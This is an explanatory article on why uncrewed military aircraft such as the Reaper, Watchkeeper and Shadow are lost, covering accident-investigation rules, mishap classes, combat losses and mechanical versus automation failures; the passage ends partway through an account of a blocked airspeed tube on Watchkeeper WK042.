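# Why autonomous military aircraft are lost: mechanical failure, hostile action, operator error and the overriding of distrusted automation

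## How autonomous military aircraft are flown and how their accidents are investigated

An autonomous military aircraft has nobody on board. A computer does some or all of the flying while people on the ground supervise. Armed forces use these aircraft mostly for surveillance and some of them for strikes, and have been losing them in accidents since the 1990s. Investigators usually trace a loss to a broken part, enemy fire or a mistake by the operator, the person who flies or supervises the aircraft from the ground. In some losses, the automation may have been working, but the operator distrusted it, overrode it (cancelled, blocked or replaced what it was doing) and so crashed a sound aircraft. Nearly all the evidence on whether this happens comes from official accident reports. Understanding them takes some knowledge of how the aircraft fly and of the rules that report writers must follow.

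### How much of the flying the computer does

Most of the "autonomous" aircraft in the accident records are highly automated and supervised, which makes them less independent than the word suggests. In *Crash Course*, a NASA history of accidents to uncrewed aircraft, Merlin (2013) distinguishes "remotely piloted" aircraft, which an operator flies with stick and rudder from a cockpit on the ground, from "autonomous" ones, which an onboard computer controls while the operator supplies directions. A person watches even the autonomous kind. In 2010, U.S. Air Force leaders chose "remotely piloted aircraft" as the name for both kinds because they wanted the civil aviation authorities to understand that people are involved at every level of autonomy.

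The Air Force's Predator, and the larger Reaper in its early years, were among the military drones that relied most on hand flying. An autopilot could hold height and heading on the way to and from the target, but a pilot landed the aircraft with a stick, throttle and pedals while watching the view from a camera in the nose. Flying this way is hard. In 1973 the NASA test pilot Einar Enevoldson flew an unpowered scale model of the F-15 fighter from a ground cockpit. Merlin writes that, without the bodily sensations of flight, Enevoldson found the workload heavier and felt time speed up. When he repeated the mission in a simulator, it had to run at one and a half times real speed before the pace felt right. Researchers measured his heart rate at 130 to 140 beats a minute, well above the 70 to 80 they had expected from test flights with the pilot aboard.

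Other aircraft have no stick for the operator to move. The operator of a Global Hawk, a large American reconnaissance aircraft that cruises at very high altitude, uses a keyboard and mouse to set waypoints or pick commands from a menu, and the computer turns these into movements of the controls. The British Army's Watchkeeper, a surveillance aircraft of up to 500 kilograms with an eleven-metre wingspan, works the same way. The Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019), the inquiry into a crash off Wales in March 2017, describes it in detail. The crew selects a mode. "Fly to Coordinate" sends the aircraft straight to a chosen position and height, and "Route" takes it from one waypoint to the next. An onboard computer does everything else, from engine start to shutdown. The computer has two halves, one flying and one shadowing, and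 a monitoring circuit switches between them when it detects a fault. If both halves fail, a simpler backup tries to hold the aircraft straight and level until the computer resets.

A Watchkeeper operator who distrusts the automation cannot take manual control. The operator can override it only by sending a different command or disabling some of the computer's functions, and must then rely on the same computer to carry out the new instruction.

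The U.S. Army's Shadow, a small catapult-launched aircraft, and its Gray Eagle, a relative of the Predator, land automatically. This is one reason the Army can crew them with soldiers who never trained as pilots. Watchkeeper also lands automatically. A radar and a beacon are placed at precisely surveyed points beside the runway, the aircraft carries a second beacon, and its onboard computer calculates the glide slope and expected landing point. The aircraft has no wheel brakes, so it stops by catching a cable across the runway with a hook.

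The Collaborative Combat Aircraft come closest to the everyday meaning of "autonomous", because a person sets the task and mission software works out much of how to do it. These American jet prototypes first flew in 2025, and the Air Force wants to send them into combat alongside crewed fighters. They have not been flying long enough to add much to the accident record.

### The control station, the link and what happens without it

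The operator commands the aircraft from a ground control station, which can be a room, a vehicle or a console. Watchkeeper's is a twenty-foot container that seats a pilot, a payload operator who runs the camera and radar, and a commander. It has space for two more people, who on the March 2017 flight were an instructor and a log-keeper. A separate crew beside the runway prepares the aircraft and starts its engine before handing over control. An optical cable connects the container to the antennas, which can be up to a kilometre away.

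A Reaper needs only a pilot and a sensor operator, but two such crews in different parts of the world often share a flight. A launch and recovery crew at the airfield handles take-off and landing, and a mission crew flies the aircraft by satellite in between. On a September 2023 flight described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report*, a crew in Africa launched a Reaper, an Air National Guard crew in Ohio took it over, and it crashed into the sea in the Middle East.

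Control is split this way because satellite links add delay. A satellite in geostationary orbit is about 36,000 kilometres up, so a signal takes roughly a quarter of a second to travel up to it and back down. The picture has to reach the pilot and the pilot's correction has to return, which takes about half a second, plus the time equipment needs to compress, encrypt and process the data. In practice the total can exceed a second. Pilots can tolerate that delay in cruise, but it is dangerous a few metres above a runway, so the airfield crew uses a direct radio link. Delay matters much less for an aircraft that follows waypoints, because the fine corrections are made on board.

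Links can also fail completely, which is called lost link. Watchkeeper carries a wide-band link for commands and video and a narrow-band link as a second route for commands. A computer on the ground checks each command for clearance above terrain, for permitted airspace and for whether the aircraft could still glide to an emergency landing place. The onboard computer then rejects any invalid command. If commands stop arriving, the aircraft begins a lost-link procedure, and if contact does not return, it flies to a suitable emergency location. American aircraft that lose their link similarly fly a route that the crew loaded beforehand, usually to a spot where they can circle until the link returns. Nobody can override an aircraft while its link is lost, although it may otherwise be working normally.

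### Two American investigations of the same crash

After a serious mishap (the armed forces' word for an accident, which they grade by damage and injury), the U.S. military normally runs two separate investigations. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021), safety investigations are meant to prevent future mishaps, and legal investigations serve every other purpose. The Air Force calls the legal kind an "accident investigation".

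The safety board investigates first. It assembles within days and has about thirty days to report, according to Air Combat Command's *Air Force Safety and Mishap Investigations* (2025). It spends the first week or so examining the crash site and interviewing witnesses, and the next two weeks on findings. The board can reach conclusions without meeting a heavy burden of proof, and it may promise witnesses confidentiality. Under the Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011), an investigator must make that promise explicitly and may do so only when a witness would not otherwise cooperate fully. No one may then use the testimony to discipline anyone or determine liability, and the public cannot obtain it through a freedom-of-information request. The same protection covers the board's analysis and its findings on cause. A service's safety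 centre may release a version of this protected material without identifying details, unless publicity has made the crash recognisable anyway.

The accident board starts only after the safety board has finished, and it receives the factual half of the safety report along with any other material that is not confidential. The U.S. Air Force's *Aerospace and Ground Accident Investigations* (2019) requires any member who sees the confidential half to leave the board, with a limited exception for its legal adviser and recorder. The accident board writes for the public and preserves evidence for lawsuits, compensation claims and disciplinary action. Only the board's president gives an opinion on the cause. A senior commander's approval of the report means only that it meets the legal requirements. The U.S. Code's *Treatment of reports of aircraft accident investigations* bars the opinion as evidence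 in any civil or criminal case that arises from the accident.

This arrangement can make operators' trust in automation harder to study. If an operator tells the safety board in confidence that they never believed the autopilot would work, the accident board has to ask again without promising confidentiality, and the answer could lead to discipline. Public American reports are therefore probably better at explaining what operators did than why they did it.

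The standard of proof for the public report is now the preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. Causes stated in older reports had to meet a stricter standard. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Propeller Failure Cited as Cause in Predator Crash* describes an older report in which the board president found the cause by "clear and convincing evidence". One earlier edition of the U.S. Air Force rules relaxed the standard for contributing factors. The Air Force was still using the preponderance standard in a report published in August 2026, which attributed the loss of a Reaper to chafed wiring inside the unit that meters fuel to the engine.

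Investigators sometimes cannot meet even the lower standard of proof. In another Reaper loss, the U.S. Air Force board president established that a coupling had failed and disconnected the propeller from the engine, but could not prove why the coupling failed because nobody could recover the wreckage.

Publication is slow. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Abbreviated Accident Investigation Report Released* (2026) announced the fuel-control report almost a year after the crash. The command's *MQ-9A Abbreviated Accident Investigation Report Released* (2025) came nearly two years after a Reaper crashed at Kanoya Air Base in Japan in August 2023. The law allows officials to release tapes and other factual material sooner if this harms neither the investigation nor national security.

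Some crashes never produce a public report. The U.S. Air Force exempts losses to direct enemy action. A commander may also waive the accident board for a destroyed remotely piloted aircraft if no safety investigation has been held or is expected and the crash damaged only federal property. The commander must first consider whether anyone is likely to file a claim and whether the press will take an interest, and cannot waive the board if the crash killed someone. The published American reports therefore omit some losses, most likely those of inexpensive aircraft that crashed on empty ground and drew little attention.

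### The British Service Inquiry

Britain uses one document for both prevention and publication. The Defence Safety Authority, the independent safety regulator and investigator within the Ministry of Defence, describes the process in *DSA 01.4 Investigations*. Its accident branch sends investigators to the scene, they write a short triage report, and the director general decides whether to convene a Service Inquiry. Only inquiries that the director general convenes start outside the military chain of command. A panel usually has a president and two members, with specialist support on human factors and law. For the March 2017 Watchkeeper crash, the president was an air force squadron leader and the members were an army major and a naval chief petty officer.

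The panel's job is to establish facts and recommend changes, without assigning blame. Its report reaches the heads of the armed services about a year after the inquiry begins, and the ministry usually publishes a version with sensitive and personal details removed. Less serious cases may go to a non-statutory inquiry, which a single investigator can run. This kind of inquiry cannot compel civilian witnesses, and its report is not routinely published. Britain's published record is therefore selective too, but where there is a Service Inquiry, outsiders can read the panel's reasoning about what the crew saw and understood. American safety boards keep such material confidential, so the Watchkeeper inquiries are unusually useful for studying trust in automation.

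The March 2017 inquiry also shows what investigators have to work with. The flight computer was at the bottom of Cardigan Bay, and searchers had not found the main wreckage when the panel reported. The Defence Safety Authority panel relied instead on what the aircraft had transmitted before it fell: engine speed, heading, pitch, and each warning that appeared on the crew's screens. Recording equipment for test engineers happened to be running in a neighbouring building. The control station had recorded the crew through five headsets and a room microphone, and the defence research company QinetiQ combined the voices and flight data into an animated reconstruction. When an uncrewed aircraft crashes, the control station and crew survive, so investigators can also ask the crew what they were thinking.

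British panels express their confidence using a fixed scale of words, which the accident branch adapted partly from climate-science guidance. On that scale, "more likely than not" means a probability above 50 per cent, the same threshold as the American "preponderance of the evidence" standard.

### Causal, contributory and aggravating factors

An accident seldom has one cause, so investigators classify factors by the part they played. In the Defence Safety Authority inquiry, a causal factor is one that led directly to the accident, alone or in combination with others. A contributory factor made the accident more likely but did not directly cause it, so the accident might still have happened without it. An aggravating factor made the outcome worse but did not help cause the accident. The panel also lists "other factors", which played no part in this accident but could matter in a future one.

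In an invented case, a mechanic leaves a coolant hose loose, the engine overheats and stops, and the aircraft comes down in a field. The loose hose is a causal factor. The hangar was badly lit, which made the mistake more likely but not inevitable, so the lighting is a contributory factor. The crew had an out-of-date telephone number for the fire brigade, and a small grass fire burned for twenty minutes and destroyed the whole aircraft. The outdated number is an aggravating factor because it made the damage worse. Investigators also find that the control station's emergency battery was flat, which they record as an "other factor" because nobody needed the battery that day.

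The labels vary even within Britain. The Ministry of Defence's *Causal Factors*, a page from its incident-reporting system, groups contributory, aggravating and other factors under the heading "causal factors", so a count of causal factors from that system would not match one from the inquiries.

U.S. Air Force accident boards define a cause more precisely, as something without which the mishap could not have occurred. A "substantially contributing factor" played an important part, but removing it would not by itself have prevented the mishap. By these definitions, the loose hose is a cause and the poor lighting is a substantially contributing factor. The board describes any human behaviour involved using a standard coding scheme, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System.

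The American test requires investigators to work out what would have happened otherwise, which they can sometimes do by experiment. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Errors Led to $25 Million Loss of MQ-9 Drone in Africa* reports that investigators recreated a Reaper's fatal flight in a simulator and found that the pilot could probably have saved the aircraft by adjusting the throttle within 18 seconds of the change to manual control. When an operator has overridden the automation, the corresponding experiment is to leave the automation in control and see whether the aircraft lands.

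## What counts as a mishap, and where losses to hostile action go

American safety boards investigate mishaps, so the definition of a mishap determines which losses they examine. The United States has lost dozens of Reapers since 2024, and most of those losses probably do not count as mishaps.

The Department of Defense defines a mishap as an unplanned event, or series of events, that damages the department's property, injures its personnel or gives them a work-related illness, or harms other people or their property as a result of the department's activities. The Air Force Safety Center's *Mishap Investigation Process* gives both an aircraft crash and a sprained ankle at work as examples. An event that causes death, injury, illness or damage is not a mishap if someone intended that outcome. The loss of an explosive drone that blows itself up on its target is therefore not a mishap, regardless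 of the drone's cost.

### Classes and cost thresholds

Officials grade each mishap by its cost and by the worst injury, and the more serious of the two sets the class. The Naval Safety Command, the U.S. Navy's safety office, lists these thresholds, which took effect on 1 October 2019:

| Class | Property damage | Death, injury or illness |
|---|---|---|
| A | $2.5 million or more, or a destroyed aircraft | Death or permanent total disability |
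| B | $600,000 to just under $2.5 million | Permanent partial disability, or three or more people in hospital as inpatients |
| C | $60,000 to just under $600,000 | Injury that costs working time beyond the day or shift when it happened |
| D | $25,000 to just under $60,000 | Other recordable injury or illness |

A destroyed aircraft normally counts as a Class A mishap whatever it cost. The Department of Defense instruction makes an exception for drones that weigh less than 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms), whose loss is Class A only if it costs enough or injures someone badly enough. Watchkeeper is light enough that the exception would cover it if it were American. Under this rule, an army could lose a cheap small drone every month and report no Class A mishaps. Another definition in the same instruction applies the cost or injury threshold to all destroyed drones, whatever their weight.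 A destroyed Reaper would still be a Class A mishap under that definition, because it costs many times the $2.5 million threshold.

The Class A threshold was $500,000 until 1989, when the Department of Defense raised it to $1 million because military equipment had become more expensive. The department's *Revision to Cost Thresholds for Accident Severity Classification* (2009) doubled it to $2 million, and the 2019 change raised it to $2.5 million, five times the 1980s figure. A landing accident that cost $2.2 million to repair was Class A in 2015 but would have been Class B in 2021. A fleet that kept having the same accidents would therefore have appeared to become safer.

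The department anticipated this problem in 2009. It was trying to cut mishap rates by 75 per cent from their fiscal 2002 level, so it had the services recalculate the 2002 rates with the new thresholds. Comparisons of old Predator figures with recent Reaper ones need the same correction. Inflation distorts the comparison in the opposite direction, because rising repair bills push more accidents into Class A while a threshold stays fixed.

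A higher threshold also draws attention away from cheaper accidents. In Military Times' *DoD is rethinking what defines a major aviation accident* (2019), the defence analyst Dan Grazier objected that under the proposed increase, small symptoms of larger problems would get less notice.

Counting destroyed aircraft avoids most of this trouble, at least for large drones. The Air Force averaged 7.2 Class A Reaper mishaps and nearly 4.6 destroyed Reapers a year between the 2015 and 2021 fiscal years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off*. The threshold can affect only the remaining 2.6 or so mishaps a year, which damaged a Reaper without destroying it. When the magazine reported these figures, the Air Force had not updated its public Reaper data since 2021.

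### The exclusion of enemy action

The Department of Defense instruction lists 21 exemptions from mishap reporting, including one for damage or injury "by direct action of an enemy" and another for sabotage, terrorism and crime. A Reaper destroyed by an enemy missile is therefore a combat loss, and officials normally count it separately from mishaps. A newly built aircraft that crashes before its acceptance flight counts as the contractor's mishap, which may keep some early losses of a new type out of the service's figures.

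The enemy-action exemption includes manoeuvring in response to hostile fire or "a perceived hostile threat", so the threat does not have to be real. Suppose a Reaper pilot mistakes sunlight flashing off a greenhouse roof for a missile launch, switches off the autopilot to turn hard, and loses control. Officials could treat the crash as enemy action, even though nobody fired, the aircraft was sound and the automation was working until the pilot overrode it. The mishap record may therefore be missing some overrides, and no one can tell from that record how many.

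Combat losses can still be recorded when they are excluded from the accident count. The U.S. Navy's aviation safety instruction *OPNAVINST 3750.6R CH-4* (2009) provided a form for a "Direct Enemy Action Mishap Report", separate from the forms for ordinary mishaps.

Britain makes a similar separation by defining air safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of injury or damage, excluding survivability in a hostile environment. The American exemption removes particular events from a count, whereas the British definition removes the whole subject of hostile-environment survivability from the work of air safety staff. They consider whether Watchkeeper's engine might stop, for example, but leave the question of whether it could get past a missile battery to the people who plan operations and buy defensive equipment.

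### What the mishap rate leaves out

Armed forces usually express safety as a mishap rate:

mishap rate = (number of mishaps ÷ hours flown) × 100,000

A hypothetical fleet flies 100,000 hours in a year. Four mishaps each destroy an aircraft, and the enemy shoots down six more. The mishap rate is 4 per 100,000 flight hours, but the fleet has lost 10 aircraft.

The next year the fleet flies 200,000 hours, many of them over enemy territory. It has six mishaps and loses 20 aircraft to missiles. The mishap rate falls to 3 per 100,000 hours, while total losses rise to 26. The rate includes the combat hours but excludes the aircraft lost to missiles during them.

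Excluding losses to hostile action also changes how important each cause looks. If operators were responsible for two of the four mishaps in the first year, operator error caused half the mishaps but only a fifth of the losses. The share of mishaps is more useful for improving training, because training in landings won't prevent aircraft from being shot down, while the share of all losses is needed to decide how many replacement aircraft to buy.

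Counting mishaps separately from losses to hostile action is useful because safety staff use the mishap rate to find problems they can correct, such as worn parts and confusing displays, and a single year of heavy missile fire would hide those problems. But readers can mistake the rate for the chance that an aircraft will return, which also depends on hostile action.

### Reapers lost over Yemen and Iran

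The Reaper was built for airspace the United States already controlled, and it is vulnerable where an enemy has air defences. The evidence on how many have been shot down varies widely in quality.

*US Lost 25% of Its Reaper Drones During Iran War* (DeCamp, 2026) puts Reaper losses in Yemen at more than 20 during the American campaigns in 2024 and 2025 against the Houthis, the movement that controls much of the country. The tally is from an anti-war news site and does not separate losses that U.S. officials confirmed from those that only the Houthis claimed. Air & Space Forces Magazine says only that the Houthis and other militias have shot down "several". The order of magnitude is plausible, but the exact number is uncertain.

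American officials have given firmer figures for the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. On 8 July, a U.S. official said Iran had shot down roughly 30 Reapers, according to ABC News' *Iran has shot down 30 US Reaper drones, US official says* (2026). On 13 August, the Washington Post, citing three U.S. officials, reported that at least 45 had been lost, about a quarter of the prewar fleet. According to the Jerusalem Post's summary of that report, a fourth official said that air defences had not brought down all of them and that in a number of cases communication between aircraft and operator had failed. The Department of Defense declined to comment.

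The American official in July was counting Reapers that Iran had shot down, while the officials in August were counting Reapers lost for any reason during operations against Iran. The difference between the two figures therefore does not show that Iran shot down 15 in five weeks. In DeCamp's subheading, all 45 are "shot down", which is more than the officials had said.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, also lists 45 Reapers. The researchers took that number from an article of 13 August that cited three U.S. officials, so it is not independent confirmation. They work from public sources and have no access to classified damage assessments, according to Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026). Their total for all types rose from 42 aircraft in May to 81 in October.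 Of those 81, 49 were drones: the Reapers, one Triton naval reconnaissance aircraft and three MQ-1s, a designation shared by the Predator and the Army's Gray Eagle. U.S. officials said that Iran had shot down at least two of the MQ-1s in September, so the August figure for Reapers may also be out of date.

Adding Iranian claims of shootdowns to the American figure could count the same aircraft twice. Iranian state media outlet Press TV's *IRGC shoots down US MQ-9 Reaper drone over Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported that the Revolutionary Guards claimed on 3 August to have shot down a Reaper with a "modern and advanced" air defence system. That aircraft may already be among the 45, or the claim may be false.

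Even with these doubts, the Air Force clearly lost Reapers much faster in operations against Iran than it does in accidents. It lost at least 45 in less than six months, whereas accidents at the 2015 to 2021 average rate would take almost ten years to destroy that many. The Reapers that Iranian fire brought down will not raise the aircraft's mishap rate. The Air Force also cannot simply order more, since ABC News reports that the manufacturer closed the production line in 2025.

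### Losses that are hard to classify

Some aircraft are lost through a combination of accident, enemy action and deliberate choice. One was a Reaper whose engine failed over the Middle East on 31 August 2025, which investigators traced to chafed wiring. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the aircraft was returning to base after 19 hours in the air, on its first flight with a new engine, when the engine stopped producing power. The automation tried to restart it five seconds later and again almost six minutes after that, but failed both times. The crew, in South Dakota, followed their checklist and tried a manual restart, then made another attempt on their own initiative, but neither worked. A liaison officer advised a soft landing to preserve the aircraft, and the crew chose a fairly flat, isolated patch of ground.

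The Reaper flew without power for nearly ten minutes and buckled its landing gear when it landed, according to *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East* (White, 2026). U.S. forces removed the sensitive equipment and demolished the rest.

The Air Force treated this as a mishap with a mechanical cause, which is reasonable because the engine failure and the forced landing were unplanned. The demolition was deliberate and would not have been a mishap on its own, but the board's summary gives a single figure of $23.6 million for the whole loss. Under the Department of Defense's costing rules, a mishap's cost excludes any further damage from rescue or salvage. If a damaged aircraft is not repaired, its cost is the lower of the estimated repair price and its value as a destroyed aircraft. The same Reaper with the same buckled landing gear might have cost far less at a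 friendly airfield. White notes that the report gave no details of the recovery or the demolition. A reader can learn why the engine stopped, but not how much of the $23.6 million was due to the engine failure and how much to where the aircraft came down.

An older Predator crash near Joint Base Balad in Iraq is easier to classify. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that an electrical overload disabled the main control computer and that the crash damaged the aircraft beyond repair. U.S. forces then destroyed the wreckage for security reasons, but the aircraft was already a loss.

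The Congressional Research Service's list of combat losses includes two transport aircraft and four helicopters that U.S. forces destroyed themselves during rescue operations in 2026. A Reaper that U.S. troops blow up can instead appear in the accident statistics.

Losses to jamming are harder to classify, because jamming alone may not bring an aircraft down. The lost-link procedure should take over, so a crash may also require a badly planned route, a software fault or too little fuel. If investigators can show that the enemy jammed the link and that this led to the crash, the exemption is best read as making the aircraft a combat loss, although officials could argue about whether the enemy's action was "direct". Any weakness in the lost-link procedure is then missing from the record, because no safety board has to ask why the procedure failed to save the aircraft. If nobody can show that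 there was jamming, the loss is a mishap, and the enemy's part in it is missing from the record. The Reapers that lost communication during the Iran war could belong in either category, since the published account does not establish whether Iran jammed them or their equipment failed.

Friendly fire counts as a mishap, even in battle. The Department of Defense explicitly excludes it from the exemption for enemy action and requires both a safety and a legal investigation. The department's definition includes fire from allied forces, so it covers the three crewed F-15E fighters that Kuwaiti air defences shot down by mistake in March 2026. The Congressional Research Service lists the same fighters among its combat losses, so adding its total to the mishap total would count them twice. A friendly-fire mishap also provides little evidence about the aircraft or its crew, because the error usually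 lies with the people who fired or with automation that misled them, as with the Patriot missile batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

A loss can be classified without the wreckage if other evidence is good enough. The Reaper that lost its propeller drive over the Mediterranean in December 2024 counts as a mechanical mishap, although nobody could recover it. *A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025) reports that the manufacturer suspected a retaining ring with a history of excessive wear. The ring was about halfway through its permitted 3,000 flight hours. Nobody could confirm that suspicion, so it is unclear whether the same part is likely to fail early on other Reapers.

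When an aircraft is lost over hostile territory and the wreckage is missing, it can be unclear whether the loss was a mishap or the result of hostile action. If the video freezes and the data stop, a missile, a jammer and a sudden electrical failure may look the same from the control station. The Congressional Research Service warns that its totals may change as officials work out what caused each loss. If officials mistake a missile strike for a mechanical failure, crews may keep flying aircraft within range of the battery that fired it. When an engine failure is attributed to enemy fire instead, no safety board looks for the worn part, and the rest of the fleet may keep flying with it.

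## Mechanical failure and automation failure

Aircraft losses caused by neither the enemy nor the crew are usually recorded as "mechanical", "equipment" or, in the U.S. Army's term, "materiel". Such labels can cover three kinds of failure: a part can break, a sensor can send false data to control software that then works as designed, or the software can make a bad calculation from good data.

A drone's engine might stop at 500 feet because of a mechanical failure, such as a seized fuel pump, or an automation failure, in which the software wrongly shuts the engine down. If the altimeter read zero and the software shut the engine down because the aircraft seemed to have landed, the software worked correctly but the data were false. If the altimeter correctly read 500 feet, the software itself was wrong. These two automation failures need different repairs.

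The distinction also affects how to judge an operator. An operator is mistaken to blame the automation when a fuel pump has seized, because it was working correctly, but may be right to distrust it when a sensor has failed, even though the software would pass every test.

### Why early drones broke so often

Williams (2004), in *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, sorted American military drone accidents by cause for the Federal Aviation Administration. The records were thin. Many accidents had only a one-sentence description, and until shortly before the study the Army had classed its drones as vehicles and treated their crashes like accidents on the ground. The main results were:

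| Fleet | Years | Accidents | Involving a failed part | Involving human factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneer (Navy and Marine Corps) | 1986–2002 | 239 | 65% | 28% |
| Hunter (Army) | 1989–2004 | 32 | 50% | 47% |
| Shadow (Army) | 1989–2004 | 24 | 42% | 21% |
| Predator (Air Force) | 1999–2003 | 12 | 42% | 67% |

An accident could count under both headings or neither, so the rows need not add up to 100 per cent. Failed parts were the more common cause in every fleet except the Predator's. Part of that difference may come from which accidents Williams had access to, because the Predator figures cover only Class A mishaps, the most serious kind, while the Army and Navy lists were not limited by class.

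Most of these aircraft were cheap. A Shadow cost $325,000 and a Pioneer $650,000, and buyers cared more about saving money than they would have with a pilot on board. Williams cites a 2003 Pentagon reliability study that traced many failures to this emphasis on low cost. Some drones had wooden propellers and poor seals against rain. Their small size also made them more vulnerable to weather. A tenth of an inch of ice on a Pioneer's wing does as much harm as an inch on a Boeing 747's. *Birds of Prey* (Nullmeyer, Herz and colleagues, 2007), a study of Predator crashes for the Air Force, reports that several types also went straight from development into operations without the usual testing and correction. It cites rates up to fiscal 2003 of 334 mishaps per 100,000 flight hours for the Pioneer, 55 for the Hunter and 32 for the Predator. The Air Force's overall Class A rate was slightly under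 two.

The Pioneer, like the Predator and the Shadow, had a single engine, which made it much more vulnerable to engine failure. If an engine fails once in every 5,000 hours, a fleet of single-engine aircraft will have 20 engine failures per 100,000 flight hours, and most of them will end in a crash or a forced landing. If each aircraft has a second engine and can fly home on either one, both must fail on the same flight to bring it down. On a ten-hour flight each engine has a 1 in 500 chance of failing, so both fail on about one flight in 250,000, or once in 2.5 million flight hours.

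That result depends on the two engines failing independently, but contaminated fuel would stop both at once. A second engine also does not protect against failures elsewhere on the aircraft. The Hunter has two engines, yet a failed part played a role in half its accidents.

Williams's Shadow figures also show how easily automation failures can be counted as mechanical ones. The Shadow lands automatically, and Williams gave failures of the landing system their own category, with 6 of the 24 accidents (25 per cent). Broken parts accounted for another 10 (42 per cent). But Williams's conclusions attribute 67 per cent of Shadow accidents at least partly to "aircraft failures", which is the sum of the two categories. The landing system was a large part of the problem, but a reader who sees only the conclusions would think the Shadow had the least reliable parts of any of these fleets. Even the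 separate category doesn't show whether the landing system failed because a component broke, its tracking data were false or its logic was wrong.

### A larger share of human error can mean fewer broken parts

The best-known finding about Predator crashes is that their causes shifted from mechanical to human. Nullmeyer and colleagues examined all 30 Class A Predator mishaps from fiscal 1997 to fiscal 2006. The Air Force Safety Center had attributed 9 of the first 15 to equipment and 6 to operators. Of the last 15, it had attributed 12 to operators, 2 to maintenance workers and 1 to equipment.

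It would be easy to conclude that Predator crews had become twice as error-prone. But the overall mishap rate more than halved over the same period, from 23 per 100,000 flight hours in 1997–2003 to less than 11 in 2004–2006. Multiplying each rate by the share of mishaps gives the number of operator-error mishaps per 100,000 hours:

- 1997–2003: 23 × 6/15 = 9.2
- 2004–2006: 11 × 12/15 = 8.8

Operators made mistakes that destroyed aircraft about as often per hour as before, while mishaps due to equipment or maintenance fell from 13.8 to 2.2 per 100,000 hours. Human error took a larger share of the total mainly because engines and other systems failed less often.

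This conclusion is less certain than it looks, because it depends on how three early crashes were classified. FlightGlobal, reporting on the same study, gave 12 mechanical mishaps among the first 15 instead of 9. That would leave at most 3 for operators, or 4.6 per 100,000 hours, and would mean that Predator crews got worse, with their error rate nearly doubling. The classification is debatable, because the Safety Center also listed a badly designed control or display as a cause in four of the six early mishaps it blamed on operators.

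Such differences are common. Nullmeyer and colleagues collected published estimates of the human share of mishaps, which ranged from 2 per cent for the Predator B (now called the Reaper) to 68 per cent for American military drones in general. For the original Predator alone, the estimates ranged from 16 to 67 per cent. Some analysts counted only Class A mishaps, others included less costly ones, and some did not say which they counted.

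In the Army, by contrast, materiel failure still caused most drone mishaps in fiscal 2019 to 2021, according to *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* (Koch, 2021), an article from the Army's safety centre. Human error accounted for 40 per cent of Shadow mishaps in those years, up from 17 per cent in the previous three. For the larger Gray Eagle, human error's share stayed at about 41 per cent over five years.

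The Shadow's overall mishap rate was rising as well. Its rate of Class B and C mishaps nearly doubled over five years, while annual flying fell from 77,286 hours to about 30,700. If the total rate had gone from 10 to 20 per 100,000 hours, for example, human-error mishaps would have gone from 1.7 to 8 and all others from 8.3 to 12. This is a rough estimate, because Koch's rates and percentages do not cover exactly the same mishaps and years, but that mismatch is unlikely to explain the increase in human error. Shadow crews apparently did have more accidents per hour, whereas the Predator's human share rose mainly because its equipment improved. Less flying may have left Shadow crews out of practice, though Koch puts more weight on poor supervision and skipped checklists.

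More recent evidence comes mostly from individual crash reports. The two Reaper losses already described, caused by a failed propeller drive in 2024 and chafed wiring in 2025, show that one bad part can still bring down a large single-engine drone.

### False data and a helicopter that "landed" at 500 feet

On 4 November 2000, the U.S. Navy was testing an early Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter whose antennas had been damaged during ground handling. According to Williams, the damage made the radar altimeter read 2 feet while the helicopter hovered at 500 feet. When the operator commanded it to land, the Fire Scout descended 2 feet, its control system calculated that it was on the ground, and the software shut down the engine, as it was designed to do after every landing.

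Investigators attributed this loss to human error because a person had damaged the antennas. That is defensible, but a part was also broken, the data were false and the software followed its rules. One could also blame the designers for letting a single altitude reading stop the engine without a check against a second source. A database that allows only one cause per loss would record only the mishandling of the antennas.

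### How a blocked tube stalled Watchkeeper WK042

The Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK042) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2018) is the fullest public account of a drone crash caused by false data. On 3 February 2017, a crew working for Thales, Watchkeeper's main contractor, launched the aircraft from West Wales Airport to test a de-icing system and flew it through cloud above the freezing level to look for ice. The aircraft never indicated any, and the panel concluded that none had formed. Liquid water more likely caused the false data.

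An aircraft measures its airspeed with a pitot tube, a small forward-facing tube open at the front. Air rams into it and raises the pressure inside. Subtracting the ordinary pressure of the surrounding air (static pressure) from the pressure in the tube (total pressure) leaves the dynamic pressure, which depends on speed:

total pressure − static pressure = ½ × air density × speed²

Watchkeeper has two such probes, of different makes, one on the nose and one on the left of the fuselage. Two electronic units each measure both probes, so the flight computer receives four readings. It compares them with one another and with an estimate it calculates from engine speed, throttle, pitch and air density. It discards any reading that differs too much and averages the rest. If it discards all four, it goes back to averaging them all.

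That arrangement has plenty of redundancy, but two probes flying through the same rain don't fail independently. The Defence Safety Authority panel thought droplets had probably entered the tubes, and that the heaters had turned water near the tip into vapour, which then condensed in the colder section behind. Either way, water blocked the passage that carries total pressure.

A plugged tube traps air at the pressure it had when the plug formed. When the aircraft climbs, the static pressure outside falls, the difference between the two pressures grows, and the computer calculates a higher speed. In a descent it calculates a lower one. At Watchkeeper's low speeds, even a small change in height causes a large error. If an aircraft were flying at a steady 60 knots at about 3,400 feet in a standard atmosphere, with every tube completely blocked, climbing 100 feet at the same speed would raise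 the reading to about 75 knots. Descending 100 feet at that speed would lower it to about 40 knots, which is below Watchkeeper's stalling speed of 43.

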